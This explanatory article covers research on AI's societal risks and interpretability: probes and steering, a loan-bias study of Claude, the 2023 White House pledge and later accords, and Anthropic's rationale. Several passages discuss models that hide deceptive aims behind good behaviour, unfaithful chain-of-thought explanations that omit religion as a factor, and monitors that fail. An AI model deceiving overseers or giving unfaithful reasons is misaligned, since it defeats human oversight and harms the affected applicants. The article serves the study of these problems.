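# Research on AI's societal risks and on how models make decisions, as safety priorities

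## What societal-risk research and interpretability research study

Societal-risk research and interpretability research are two branches of work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Societal-risk research studies the harm that the use of AI may do to groups, institutions or the economy, such as discrimination by a lender, job loss, or a weakening of people's own judgement. Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model to explain why it produces a given output. In July 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would work on both. The two fields use different methods, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a separate team for each, called Societal Impacts and Interpretability.

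Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend. It overlaps only partly with societal risk. A bank's model that rejects applicants because of their religion, against the bank's wishes, is poorly aligned and also a societal risk. But a well-aligned model can pose a societal risk too, for example if it does a clerk's work exactly as the employer asked and the clerk loses their job as a result.

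### How researchers study societal risk

There is no agreed list of societal risks, as Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. Their review covers seven categories: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. It leaves out effects on inequality, trust and employment because those depend on where and how people use a model.

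Societal-risk research can be grouped by method. Some researchers test a model's outputs for bias by giving it many job or loan applications that differ only in one detail, such as the applicant's name, and comparing its answers. Others run experiments in which volunteers use an AI system, and measure changes in the volunteers' beliefs, judgement or wellbeing. Others study how people use AI in practice, for instance by sampling conversations with a model and sorting them by the kind of work involved.

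*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) makes nearly the same distinctions, and its example of misinformation shows why one method isn't enough. An output test can measure how often a model gets facts wrong. Whether people believe the wrong answers depends on who reads them and how the application labels them, so measuring belief requires an experiment with readers. The effect on public trust in the media depends on institutions such as fact-checkers and may appear only once millions of people use the system, when it is hard to separate from other changes in society. Experiments can also miss effects, such as growing isolation, that may take longer to develop than most studies last.

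Developers also test whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. These tests measure what the model is able to do, because giving a determined user serious help even once may be enough to worry about. Societal-risk researchers mostly study ordinary use, where the harm to each person may be too small to notice and the number of people affected may be very large. Reuel and colleagues treated the two separately, excluding evaluations in areas such as biosecurity from their count. Anthropic assigns cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems to its Frontier Red Team, and the study of real-world use to its Societal Impacts team.

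The two are less clearly separated in published documents. Developers mix them in the system card, a report on a model's capabilities and safety tests published with the model, where results on bias and on weapons can appear a few pages apart. Classifications of harm mix them too. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, for example, puts malicious use in the same list of six harm areas as misinformation and stereotyping. So a long safety chapter in a system card is poor evidence of work on societal risk. Reuel and colleagues reviewed 186 reports that developers published at release and found that coverage of social impact was sparse and often superficial, and that reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining.

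### From text to output

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the lists and adds the results to them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this running total, which specialists call the residual stream, as the central pathway for information through the model. The numbers a model computes along the way are called its activations. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers in the running total for each token.

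After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, a standard function turns those scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token from them. The software then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. If the text is a loan application that ends with a request for a yes or no, everything that affects the answer has to reach the list at the last position, because only that position has access to the whole text.

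The weights are the fixed numbers that govern all this arithmetic. Nobody writes them. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that come out of it. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can print them, all twelve billion of them in a mid-sized model, but none carries a label, and what any one of them contributes depends on the others and on the text. Single neurons, the obvious units to look at, tend to respond to several unrelated things. (Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few items from a large dictionary, are one attempt to find better units.)

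In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, says a researcher can record billions of a network's activations within minutes but then has to make sense of them. He reduces that task to finding out what information the network holds and what information it uses. Much of the difficulty in the field arises because a model can hold information that plays no part in its answer.

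### Directions, probes and steering

In a hypothetical example, a model's activations contain just two numbers. The model reads each of two loan applications twice, once with a sentence about the applicant's religion and once without it.

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Application A | (1, 2) | (3, 4) |
| Application B | (3, 0) | (5, 2) |
| Average | (2, 1) | (4, 3) |

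Subtracting one average from the other gives (4, 3) − (2, 1) = (2, 2). The result is a direction, which is a pattern across activations that corresponds to a concept, written as a vector. Neither number is enough on its own, because a 3 in first place occurs both with and without the sentence, and so does a 2 in second place. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) computes its directions by the same subtraction, in a small model with 2,304 numbers where this example has two.

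A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict whether a concept is present. In this example, the probe could add the two numbers and predict "religion" whenever the total exceeds 5. The total is 3 in both cases without the sentence and 7 in both cases with it, so the probe classifies all four correctly.

Steering means adding or removing a direction while the model runs, to see how its behaviour changes. The usual formula is h′ = h + αv, where h is the activation, v is the direction and α is the strength. For application A without the sentence, adding the direction at strength 1 changes the activation from (1, 2) to (3, 4), which is the same activation the sentence would have produced.

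Whether the decision changes depends on the rest of the model. A model that approves a loan only when the first number is larger than the second would refuse application A at both (1, 2) and (3, 4). A model that approves a loan only when the first number is above 2 would refuse A at (1, 2) and approve it at (3, 4). The probe is perfect in both models, but religion affects the decision only in the second.

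Real models behave like this too. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, and recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, used 50 concepts and four families of models to identify three further conditions for steering to work. The later layers must be sensitive to movement along the direction, words that express the concept must already be fairly likely in that text, and the push must point towards those words rather than others. Low sensitivity cut the effect of steering by 84%, and unlikely words cut it by 95%. A push that pointed the wrong way could suppress the concept it was meant to promote. The later layers were sensitive to only around 1% of the available dimensions, and these varied from one text to the next, so a direction that works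 on one loan application may do little on another.

Statistical significance doesn't guarantee that a direction affects a model's behavior either. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports removing a direction linked to giving up an answer in each of three models. The weakest direction, with a quality score of 0.632, was clearly better than chance, but removing it changed nothing. Removing one that scored 0.710 also changed nothing, while removing one that scored 0.778 reduced flipped answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold, but they are enough to justify suspicion of any paper that reports a probe without testing whether the direction affects behavior.

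### What each kind of evidence can establish about a loan refusal

A US lender that turns down an application must disclose its principal reasons, according to the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). When a language model turns down the application, researchers can look for the reasons in the model's behaviour across many inputs, the reasoning it writes out, and its activations.

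Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application with identical finances but a different sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model refused one and approved the other, without giving religion as a reason in either answer. It wrote in the refusal that the applicant's debt was too high for his income, and in the approval that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debt-to-income ratio.

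One such pair proves little, because a model can answer the same question differently on two tries. But across 2,500 applications, the model approved the versions that mentioned a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, a gap that chance would almost never produce. This is good evidence that the sentence shifts decisions on average. It doesn't show whether religion caused this particular refusal, how it might have done so, or whether the shift is unfair. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift that an attribute of the input causes, fair or not.

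When a model's behaviour shows no gap between groups, the result is harder to interpret. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five current models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a significant difference after statistical correction. But when the models were asked what the side-by-side comparisons of identical applications had been for, 89% of responses identified them, unprompted, as fairness or bias tests. The order of the list also shifted rankings at least as much as any demographic effect measured. The results of an audit like this apply to the format it used, which may differ from the one a bank uses.

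The second source is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give a reason to take it seriously in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. In the design behind nearly all leading models, information can travel from later layers back to earlier ones only through the tokens that the model has written, so a long enough calculation has to pass through the text. A loan decision probably doesn't need a calculation that long. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) restricted a model to a single letter for approve or deny, and its approvals still rose with the applicant's credit score.

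The reasons a model writes down may therefore differ from the factors that produced its output. An explanation is called faithful when it reports those factors. In the Claude example, the debt ratio may well have counted against the applicant, but it was the same in both versions and so cannot explain why the decisions differed. Across the cases where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports omissions even on tasks hard enough that the model needed its written reasoning, though it covers only harmless behaviours. An investigator can treat a mention of religion as a lead but learns very little from its absence.

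Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but write in their own name, built 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in names associated with Black or White Americans. Google's Gemma-3-12B approved 27.27% of the White-name applications and 27.13% of the Black-name ones, so it would pass an audit of its outputs. The researchers then took the difference between the model's average activations for the two groups, much as in the table above, and added the resulting direction to 32 White-name applications that the model had approved. Adding it in the middle layers at their strongest setting turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. A direction computed from pairs of names within one racial group did far less, which suggests that the effect comes from race and not from swapping names.

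The model holds information about race in a form that can change a mortgage decision, but the near-equal approval rates suggest that it mostly does not use that information on this task when nobody interferes. The push was also very large, since the researchers took a direction about 1% of the size of a typical activation and multiplied it by 40. Pushing Black-name refusals the opposite way had much less effect. The asymmetry was reversed in a second model, and the method produced no reliable flips in a third. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its results are better read as a warning about what an output audit can miss than as proof that Gemma discriminates.

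For the refused applicant, the equivalent test would be to find the direction that represents religion, remove it while the model processes his application, and check whether the model still refuses him. This requires access to the model's internals. Anyone with the hardware can try the test on Gemma, because Google publishes its weights. Only Anthropic could run it on Claude, the model that refused him, because Claude's weights are not published.

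## The 2023 White House pledge and whether companies kept it

The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) contains eight numbered commitments grouped under safety, security and trust. The seventh is research on societal risks. Interpretability is mentioned only once, in the explanation of the first commitment, which is about red-teaming, or attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

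### What the companies promised

In that one sentence, the companies promised to advance AI safety research, "including on the interpretability of AI systems' decision-making processes", and to make their systems harder to misuse. The sentence begins with "To support these efforts", referring to red-teaming, so the companies presented interpretability research as an aid to testing. They specified no budget, deadline or result for it.

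Commitment seven has a clearer heading, in which companies promise to "prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems", with bias, discrimination and privacy as examples. The explanation below it is much looser. The companies commit "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product), advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children and managing the risks of AI. Only the second item is explicitly research, and it may or may not include research on bias. Commitment seven does not mention job loss or weakened human judgement, both now large parts of the field.

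The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a fact sheet for the announcement, repeats the promise on societal risks almost word for word but omits interpretability.

Seven companies signed the pledge in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

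In the July text, commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. For the September round, the White House changed the comparison to the signing company's own most advanced model. Otherwise, those commitments would have required little of a company like Adobe, which might never build a model ahead of the whole industry. This limit on scope hardly affects the two research promises, because neither mentions particular models.

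The companies agreed to publish reports on significant new models, including test results and effects on fairness, but not to report on their research. On the day of the announcement, O'Brien and Miller (2023) pointed out in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. They quoted James Steyer, head of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, who doubted that technology companies "actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges.

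### How the companies scored

The most thorough attempt to check whether companies kept the pledge came from outside government. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and answered each for all 16 companies. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-question combinations, and the whole group settled their disagreements.

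The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial, though two people guessing at random would agree on about half. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments and cite commitment seven as the clearest example.

The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came top with 25 out of 30, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores for individual commitments ranged from 23% for protecting model weights against theft to 92% for labelling AI-generated content.

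Eight companies received full marks for labelling audio and images because their main models do not produce either. Leaving out those 32 points and the questions they were awarded for lowers the overall share from 53% to 50%.

Companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the rest averaged 41%. Membership alone earned two of the rubric's 30 points, which can explain at most 7 percentage points of the gap. Wang and colleagues also found that the first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Since both groups had had more than 15 months to publish something, the researchers suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better.

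Companies averaged 55% on commitment seven. Each company's score is the share of the four indicators that it met.

| Indicator | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Inflection | Adobe | Companies meeting it, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empower trust and safety teams | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| Advance AI safety research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 12 |
| Advance privacy | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 10 |
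| Protect children | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 11 |
| Score | 100% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 25% | |

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce also scored 75%. Apple, Cohere, IBM and Palantir scored 50%, and Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI scored 25%.

Although the commitment was about research, a company could meet three of the four indicators without doing any. Adobe earned the child-protection point by scanning for known abuse images. Google met the indicator on trust and safety teams by having its team review products before launch, and Inflection met it by authorising its team to block malicious users. Salesforce earned the privacy point with a product feature that reduces the personal data in prompts. Inflection scored 50% although Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it had contributed safety research of its own.

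The remaining indicator does concern research, but not the kind described in the heading of commitment seven, which names bias. Scale AI earned the point with a benchmark related to weapons of mass destruction. Adobe received no point for its published work on fairness in language models, with the explanation that "we do not consider this as AI safety research".

Wang and colleagues built each indicator from phrases in the pledge. For commitment seven, they took those phrases from the loose explanation, which does not mention research on bias. The choice is defensible, but as a result none of the 30 indicators measures whether a company does such research. The scoring does cover bias in two other places, as one of the risks that red-teaming should cover and as a topic for public reports on models.

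No indicator mentions interpretability either. The three indicators for commitment one cover internal red-teaming, external red-teaming and the range of risks tested, but leave out the commitment's sentence on interpretability. The topic appears only in the evidence for Anthropic, which earned its point for safety research by describing research directions that included interpretability. A company that closed its interpretability team would keep the same score if it kept publishing other safety research.

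The 55% average is therefore poor evidence about either priority. It shows that most of these companies had public documents on privacy, child protection and some form of safety work, but not how much they studied bias or the internal workings of their models.

### What public documents can and cannot prove

Even with better indicators, this kind of score would be a poor measure of effort. A company received a point if the researchers found at least one document that met their criterion, so one paper counted as much as a hundred, and budgets and staff numbers were not considered. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step when the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child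 sexual exploitation.

A "no" is even weaker evidence, since it means only that the search found nothing good enough. The companies promised public reports under commitment six but not under commitment seven, so a company may have kept its research promise in private. The search can also miss relevant work, or the scorers can decide not to count it. Anthropic got a "no" for advancing privacy, although in 2024 it had published Clio, a tool for studying how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. Whether Clio should count is debatable, because its main purpose is to study use.

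The search also covered everything from the start of 2023, half a year before the first companies signed, so it could credit companies for things they published before the pledge. Anthropic earned its point for a description of research directions from March 2023, four months before the pledge. The description is good evidence that Anthropic planned to work on interpretability, but it is no evidence that the pledge influenced this plan. To find out whether a promise changes behaviour, one would need to know what each company was doing beforehand. Partly for this reason, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies could publish a report six months after making a commitment.

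A year after the pledge, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the companies directly about their progress, and six of the first seven signatories replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found that companies had invested in safety research and made progress on technical steps such as red-teaming, but less on sharing information and reporting publicly. The companies' own accounts need checking, though. Salesforce, for instance, said its programme of rewards for finding security flaws fulfilled the commitment on reporting by outsiders, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

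Anthropic has a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each. Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same, but note that such a list does not prove the actions were sufficient.

### Counting papers

Publication counts measure research more directly. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from six American universities and five companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All five companies were in the first group to sign the pledge, with DeepMind covered by Google's signature.

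A search using keywords, and then a language model, found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 with authors at the companies and 795 with authors at the universities. A language model then sorted each paper into exactly one of eight categories based on its title and abstract. One category is interpretability and transparency, another is ethics and bias, and a third covers effects on people after a product's release, such as persuasion and addictive design.

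Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, while attention to bias had waned. Research on effects after release had been a low priority at the companies throughout. In their summary, they claim that only academics now pay attention to ethics and bias, but in their detailed results they say only that the subject is far more prominent in academic work. Even this milder finding is awkward for the signatories, because bias is the first example in the heading of commitment seven.

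They also report that only 4% of the companies' papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These are shares of all papers on generative AI, not just safety papers. They also depend on a keyword search of titles and abstracts. The keywords include "hiring" but no general term for employment or job loss, so a study of AI's effect on wages could easily go uncounted. The behavioural category is still worryingly small. After adjustment for shared authorship, it contained 6 company papers and 16 academic ones on matters such as flattery and persuasion, and none covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

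The rule of one category per paper works badly for research that joins the two priorities. In their study of mortgage decisions, for example, Tripathy and Buckmann look for race inside a model's activations. The study would have to count as either interpretability or bias, and the other category would look smaller than it is.

Google DeepMind had 969 papers on generative AI, Microsoft 369, Meta and OpenAI 64 each, and Anthropic 62, with credit for each paper divided among its authors' institutions. These totals are hard to compare because they include research on making models more capable and their sources differ by company. Strauss and colleagues added research from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, including blog posts, but not from Meta's. They left out system cards, which contain some of the relevant test results.

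A company's publication count can also fall because it has stopped publishing work that it still does. Strauss and colleagues see some evidence of a broad decline in public AI research between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind, and they cite a Financial Times report that DeepMind had slowed its releases to protect its competitive position. They argue that companies have a particular reason to keep quiet about harms from their own products, because a published finding could hurt sales or help someone suing them. If so, published counts would understate work on societal risks more than work on interpretability, which seldom makes a product look bad directly. This is plausible, but no one outside the companies can measure it.

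Strauss and colleagues criticize interpretability's place in safety research. They note that Anthropic promoted work on its models' inner workings while reporting that people were using Claude for recruitment fraud and malware, and they argue that research on safeguards after release had not kept up. Their counts show neglect of what happens after release, but not that funding for interpretability caused it. Anthropic also has its own reasons for funding both.

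### What later promises kept

Four later documents cover some of the same topics, but all of them give interpretability little attention. The G7's code of conduct, published in October 2023, has 11 points, which Wang and colleagues describe as covering data protection, risk management, technical standards and transparency reports. One point keeps research on societal risks as a priority, again with bias and privacy among the examples. The code has no separate promise on interpretability. Companies did not sign it as they had signed the White House pledge, so it is harder to hold any one of them to it.

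At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already signed the White House pledge. Research on societal risks still appears in the new document, but in an introductory list of good practices. The main commitments are about managing severe risks, and being accountable for that work and open about it. There is again no separate commitment on interpretability.

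The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is the only one of the four backed by a law. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, which under the code include harmful manipulation of people as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. These developers must therefore do some societal-risk work, by assessing their own models before and after release, but they do not have to fund wider research on bias or employment, or any research on interpretability.

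On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new one-page accord of voluntary promises. All the companies except xAI had signed the 2023 pledge. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess them, and a board committee will oversee the process.

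These four layers of control include neither research priority. They leave out bias, discrimination, privacy and employment, as well as interpretability. A company might use interpretability to monitor alignment, but another method would meet the accord equally well.

The accord fixes part of what was wrong with the 2023 pledge by giving somebody the job of checking. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor appointed by the government or on a single method of testing, and plan to work out standards among themselves. The auditors will also look at controls on a company's models, but not at whether the company studies how those models affect society.

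The 2023 promises have not formally ended. Wang and colleagues point out that they outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI, which was later rescinded. The companies said in 2023 that they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The new accord is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), so it gives the five companies that signed both documents no reason to treat their earlier promises on research as expired.

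## Anthropic's case for funding both, and the objections

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published before the White House pledge, included research plans for both interpretability and societal impacts. The company argued from the premises that AI will probably improve very quickly, that rapid progress brings two kinds of danger, and that nobody knows how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe.

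### Rapid progress and two kinds of danger

In 2019, several people who later founded Anthropic helped show that AI models improve predictably when developers make them larger and train them on more data. The computation used to train the largest models was growing about tenfold a year, and models had already overcome supposed obstacles such as logical reasoning. Training a model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so developers could spend much more. AI was also starting to help with AI research, which could speed up progress further. Anthropic concluded that AI might be able to automate most or all knowledge work in the not-too-distant future.

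The company thought this more likely than not, though it admitted that its own work might bias it. It argued that this only had to be plausible to justify serious preparation, so even someone who gives rapid automation a one in five chance could accept the premise. AI's help with AI research has grown since. By October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode had cited Anthropic's own measurement that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the list of criticisms in which Calvin cites it in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

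The first danger is misalignment. People may fail to notice when a system more competent than they are pursues the wrong goals, just as a chess novice struggles to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. The second is that rapid progress would disrupt society by changing employment, the economy, and the balance of power within and between countries.

Anthropic expected each danger to make the other worse. For example, disruption could start competitive races in which companies or governments deploy systems they have no good reason to trust. This link makes job loss and hidden goals parts of one safety problem. The link is plausible but speculative, and a reader who rejects it could still support both kinds of research for separate reasons.

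### If safety is easy, hard or impossible

Anthropic described three scenarios for how hard safety could turn out to be and planned research that would be useful in each, without trying to predict which would occur.

In the optimistic scenario, a catastrophic safety failure is very unlikely because existing training methods are already largely good enough. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The main remaining risks are extensions of familiar problems, such as toxic output and deliberate misuse, along with widespread automation and shifts in international power. The strongest part of the case for societal-risk research is that it is needed even if alignment goes well. It is also needed if alignment goes badly, because the disruption comes from the speed of progress.

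It doesn't follow that Anthropic should do this research itself, and the company wrote that universities and civil society groups would have to do much of it. But Anthropic holds the records of how people use Claude, so outsiders can't study that use properly without its help. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* team promises on its current web page to publish what it learns and support outside researchers.

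In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility that enough focused work can prevent. Anthropic expected its safety research to make the most difference here. At the easier end, it could keep improving its existing training methods. At the harder end, the most promising approach seemed to be mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer a neural network into algorithms that people can understand, much as a programmer might work out what an unknown and possibly dangerous program does.

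In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people. Anthropic's job would then be to gather evidence that safety methods cannot prevent disaster, and to warn the world's institutions so that they stop the development of dangerous AI.

The worst scenario may look like the best one until very powerful systems exist. Anthropic expected that, if its other research went well, it would produce models that seem aligned even on very hard tests, including "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to reveal bad intentions. Such a model may be aligned, or it may be pretending. The company thought that telling the two apart would be nearly impossible with other approaches and "merely very difficult" with interpretability.

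A made-up example shows the difference this could make. Suppose 10 of 100 models are deceptive and only pretend to be good. A behavioural test catches one of them and wrongly flags no good models. Of the 99 models that pass, 9 (about 9%) are deceptive, so the developer has learned almost nothing. If a check of the models' internals caught 8 of the 10, again with no false alarms, 2 of the remaining 92 (about 2%) would be deceptive. That is a large improvement, but it would not satisfy a developer who needs near certainty before releasing a model.

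Critics have also asked what Anthropic would do if the evidence pointed to a pessimistic scenario. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the company promised to sound the alarm in that case but did not clearly explain how it would decide to stop building more powerful models.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, adopted six months after *Core views*, did commit the company to stop development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, chief science officer Jared Kaplan explained that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger accepts Kaplan's reasoning, and it is hard to fault. But dropping the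 commitment weakens the 2023 argument, because a warning from research is worth less if the company receiving it has not committed to act on it.

The warning could still persuade others to act. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to block model releases. He recalls this in a reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz also reprints.

### Amodei's race between understanding and capability

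In April 2025 Amodei made a longer case for interpretability, and set a deadline for it, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He traced many of the dangers of AI to the fact that nobody can see why a model does what it does. Developers therefore cannot rule out harmful behaviour, and they discover the tricks that make a model reveal dangerous information only by trying them one at a time. They also cannot catch a model planning to deceive, so the debate about whether AI will seek power rests on theoretical arguments that some people find convincing and others laughable.

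Amodei also wanted interpretability to serve as an independent check on alignment, just as developers usually keep some examples out of a model's training data to check what it has really learned. If developers trained a model to produce reassuring activations, those activations would no longer be an independent check. Even repeatedly using the check to adjust training would gradually make it less reliable.

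He wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reach the point by 2027 where it "can reliably detect most model problems". He bet that a sophisticated and reliable scan that works even on very advanced AI would take five to ten years, until 2030 to 2035. Yet he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

On these dates, powerful AI could arrive years before the interpretability scan. Amodei hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a one- or two-year lead over China, and that they could use part of it to make interpretability work. But if powerful AI arrived in 2027 and the scan in 2030, even the whole lead would cover at most two of the three years between them. He also doubted that companies would agree to slow down.

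But Amodei thought interpretability could be useful before it was complete, because every advance would improve the chance of finding a problem. He cited an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams worked out what was wrong, some of them using interpretability tools.

The researchers Horvitz and West warned in 2026 that understanding of AI was lagging behind its capability. Anthropic acknowledged a similar risk in the prospectus for its share sale that October. Now that AI contributes to the company's research, progress could run "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to the prospectus, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

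### The reasons OpenAI and Google DeepMind give

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) divides the dangers in much the same way, naming human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption as the main kinds of failure. OpenAI makes a more modest case for interpretability in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). It expects interpretability to help people oversee models and to give early warning of unsafe behaviour, as a complement to other safety work such as red-teaming.

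Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) covers artificial general intelligence, AI that matches skilled people across most mental work. It names four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks, which arise when many people and systems interact, without any single one being at fault. Much of the social disruption that worries Anthropic would count as structural risk. The paper concentrates on technical defences against misuse and misalignment, and treats interpretability as one of several techniques that can strengthen those defences.

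In these documents, both companies value interpretability, but neither relies on it for the harder scenarios the way Anthropic did in 2023. A developer can therefore have good reasons to fund this research and still reject Anthropic's view of its importance.

### Whether interpretability can deliver

Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, answered Amodei within weeks in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), a post that gives his personal views. He accepts that a capable deceiver could fake good behaviour, and he once concluded from this that interpretability was the realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks that people who argue this way hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability.

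Current tools capture only part of what a model computes, and researchers seldom have a known correct answer to check their explanations against. Showing that a model contains no deceptive plan is also much harder than finding one. Nanda doesn't expect any current approach, whether it studies behaviour or internals, to be highly reliable for systems far more capable than people. He would keep interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

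Amodei's own figures support the point about proving that deception is absent. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features, or concepts represented in the model, in a medium-sized commercial model. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, researchers had identified about 3% at most, and a deceptive plan could involve concepts they had not found.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than Nanda's title suggests. Amodei wanted to combine interpretability with other techniques for training and testing models, and said it was not the only tool for reducing risk. In the example of the 100 models, Nanda's argument is compatible with a fall from 9% to 2%, but not with a fall to nearly zero. His objection weakens the case for funding the research less than it weakens Anthropic's hope in 2023 that inspecting a model might one day provide "strong guarantees of safety".

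Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott make an objection that bears more directly on funding. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that years of work on mechanistic interpretability have brought little practical insight, and that its aim is mistaken. A large model's behaviour emerges from billions of interacting numbers, so any account short enough for a person to grasp will probably leave out something important. They list methods that fell short of early hopes, including sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind cut back its work on these in 2025 after poor results.

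Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather researchers start from directions, like the one for race in the mortgage study, and use them to monitor and control the model. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he has a stake in the comparison. The approach still involves studying what happens inside a model, so the objection applies only to reverse engineering a model piece by piece and is not a reason to abandon interpretability.

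Anthropic offered some answers in 2023. It called mechanistic interpretability a "big, risky bet", pointed to early successes with image models and small language models, and said it would change direction if other work looked more promising. In 2025 Amodei added that researchers had traced some of the steps in a large model's reasoning. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, its concept of Dallas activated its concept of Texas, which helped produce the answer "Austin".

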